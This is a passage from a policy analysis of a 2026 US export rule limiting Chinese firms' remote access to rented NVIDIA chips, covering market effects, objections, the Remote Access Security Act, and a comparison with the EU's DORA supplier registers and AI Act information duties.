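In the warning to neoclouds that CNBC reported, the chip sellers objected to any Chinese customers. This went further than the rule, which permits rentals below the limit, and larger ones with a licence.

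The sellers' caution makes commercial sense. A neocloud's small Chinese customer may grow, turn out to share an owner with another customer, or use chips at a linked site. To supply that neocloud, the seller would have to keep checking for all of this, and US export law allows fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. When other buyers are waiting, refusing the sale is cheaper. As a result, lawful customers lose access, including Chinese companies that need only a few dozen chips.

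Shipments to Southeast Asia also slowed. Server makers including Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that NVIDIA would not let their orders ship for now, according to a Financial Times report cited in Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*. Many of those orders needed a licence under the new country requirement, so the pause may mostly reflect that rule rather than suspicion of particular customers.

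Sellers then looked for other buyers. Jack Duhamel, president of the chip marketplace GPU Mart, said that sellers had offered deals covering thousands of B300 chips since the announcement, and that one seller had given the rule as its reason. Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* that some Asian data centres tried to rent their machines to American customers instead.

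Rents for the B300 fell by about 7% over a month. Part of that month came before the rule, and Leon gives no figures for a comparable chip in a market that Chinese renters didn't use, so the fall doesn't reliably measure the rule's effect. It is also small compared with the recent rise in CoreWeave's rents for older chips. If American customers take most of the spare machines, the rule may have little lasting effect on prices.

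None of this yet shows how much computing power Chinese companies have lost. Some operators may be waiting for the February deadline, and smuggling continues. A vendor in Shenzhen told a newspaper that he also sells to Russians and Iranians (Stan, 2026, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*).

### Objections and replies

Supporters argue that a ban on buying chips makes little sense if the same company can rent them. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited such gaps "for years". Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer described the rule as a way to "close off indirect access", whether through smuggling or data centres in third countries.

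Some critics think the rule could increase smuggling. National Law Review suggests there was less reason to smuggle chips into China while companies there could apparently rent them lawfully. A developer that loses its rented machines may now pay more for smuggled ones. The licences for five countries partly address this by letting BIS examine a buyer before the chips leave. They won't help with a shell company that gives convincing answers and closes after one shipment, but location checks might.

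Industry has a more immediate worry, the cost of compliance. A distributor may have to investigate the owners of hundreds of companies it has never dealt with, in countries whose company registers reveal little about ownership. Before the rule came out, Powers (2026) warned in *Mind the Gap* that Commerce was stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry. The government can reply that sellers are better placed than it is to get ownership information, because they can refuse to deliver until they get an answer. That reply is persuasive for NVIDIA, which has the staff to visit data centres, but weaker for a small distributor.

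Host countries have reason to object too. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import under a reporting requirement. The US can answer that it has more legal power over American companies and can more easily get their records, but the rule still gives American companies an advantage over local ones. The US has also said that it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in its export rules. A host government could reasonably resent being punished over violations of a foreign law.

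At least one host country has begun to collect more information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those records would show how many chips a data centre should contain and roughly how heavily they are used, but wouldn't identify remote users.

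China has threatened countermeasures. It could also rely more on its own chips, as critics of export controls have long expected. Supporters can reply that China was already trying to replace American chips, and that renting them helped its developers compete in the meantime.

### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS may lack the legal power for parts of the rule. Congress gave it authority over exports, re-exports and transfers, and WilmerHale questions whether that covers a foreign company renting out computing power. BIS can answer that it is regulating the chips and their use, as it does with other controlled goods. Its case looks strongest when a seller ships chips knowing they are for a restricted use, and weaker when the chips have been abroad for years and only the customer changes.

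The Remote Access Security Act would address this by giving the government explicit power to restrict cloud access to controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). On 12 November, three House committee chairmen asked for it to be included in the annual defence bill, together with the Chip Security Act (National Herald, *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access*). The Senate had not approved it by late November. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

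NVIDIA has warned customers that the bill would give the government broader control over cloud services and could expose providers and their customters to legal action. The warning seems fair, since the bill is meant to broaden control. The bill could also allow restrictions on renting chips located inside the US, because a chip can be accessed remotely without being exported. It would only give the government the power to impose restrictions, and BIS would still have to decide how much computing to restrict and whom sellers must ask.

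### Two European designs

European law deals with different problems. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025, is meant to keep them running when a technology supplier fails. The AI Act regulates AI models and products. The table compares the information duties in both laws with those in the American designs.

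| Rule | Who has to ask or tell whom | What happens if an answer is missing or false | Where it stops looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud proposal of 2024 | American clouds would have asked foreign customers, and made foreign resellers ask theirs | The cloud would have had to drop a reseller that failed to comply | At the reseller's customers |
| US remote access rule of 2026 | The chip seller asks the data centre, which asks its customers | If it is missing, the law presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use; if it is false, an unsuspecting seller may escape blame | Formally at the restricted company; in practice at the last company that answers honestly |
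| DORA register | The bank asks its supplier about subcontractors | The bank stays responsible, and its supervisor can order it to correct the register | At subcontractors that support an important service |
| AI Act | The model's developer tells companies that build products with it | The European Commission can fine the developer | Usually at the company that builds the product |

DORA requires each financial company to keep a register of its technology suppliers and give it to supervisors. The register ranks each supplier by its place in the chain. Suppose a bank buys a fraud-detection service from an application company, which gets its model through a model platform, which runs on another company's cloud. The application company has rank 1, the platform rank 2 and the cloud operator rank 3. This rank is close to depth, but it counts up from the user instead of down from the chip maker.

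For an ordinary service, the bank has to list only its direct supplier. For a critical or important one, it must also list the subcontractors whose failure could seriously disrupt the service. A company that only sold chips to the cloud operator would normally not appear.

European supervisors' draft standard on subcontracting would have required banks to monitor the whole chain of subcontractors for important services, but the Commission rejected that requirement in January 2025 because it went beyond what the law allowed. A bank can require its direct supplier to report changes among subcontractors, but it has no contract with those subcontractors and may have no way to check the report.

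Registers can contain many errors even when companies fill them in honestly. In a 2024 trial, about 1,000 financial companies submitted registers to the European supervisors, and only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data checks. Many of the others failed just a few checks, often because information was missing.

A supervisor can also check a register against thousands of others, which a chip seller can't do. If 50 banks use the same application company and 49 list the same cloud operator behind it, the missing entry in the fiftieth register stands out. This check wouldn't catch a supplier that gave all 50 banks the same false answer. In November 2025 the supervisors used the registers to help designate 19 technology suppliers as critical to European finance, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. They can now question those suppliers directly and fine them for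 withholding information.

The AI Act doesn't require a model's developer to find out who its customers' customers are. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give companies that build products with their models information about the models' abilities and limits, how to integrate them and what kinds of data they were trained on. For models that were on the market before then, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from this duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls "systemic risk".

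The maker of a "high-risk" product, such as one that helps select job applicants, must also give instructions to the businesses that use it. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for most uses.

Developers have a strong reason to answer the Commission truthfully, because since August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it false information. But the documents describing a model don't prove which model answered a particular request. An application company that buys from a dishonest reseller could hold accurate documentation for Claude while its customers receive answers from another model.
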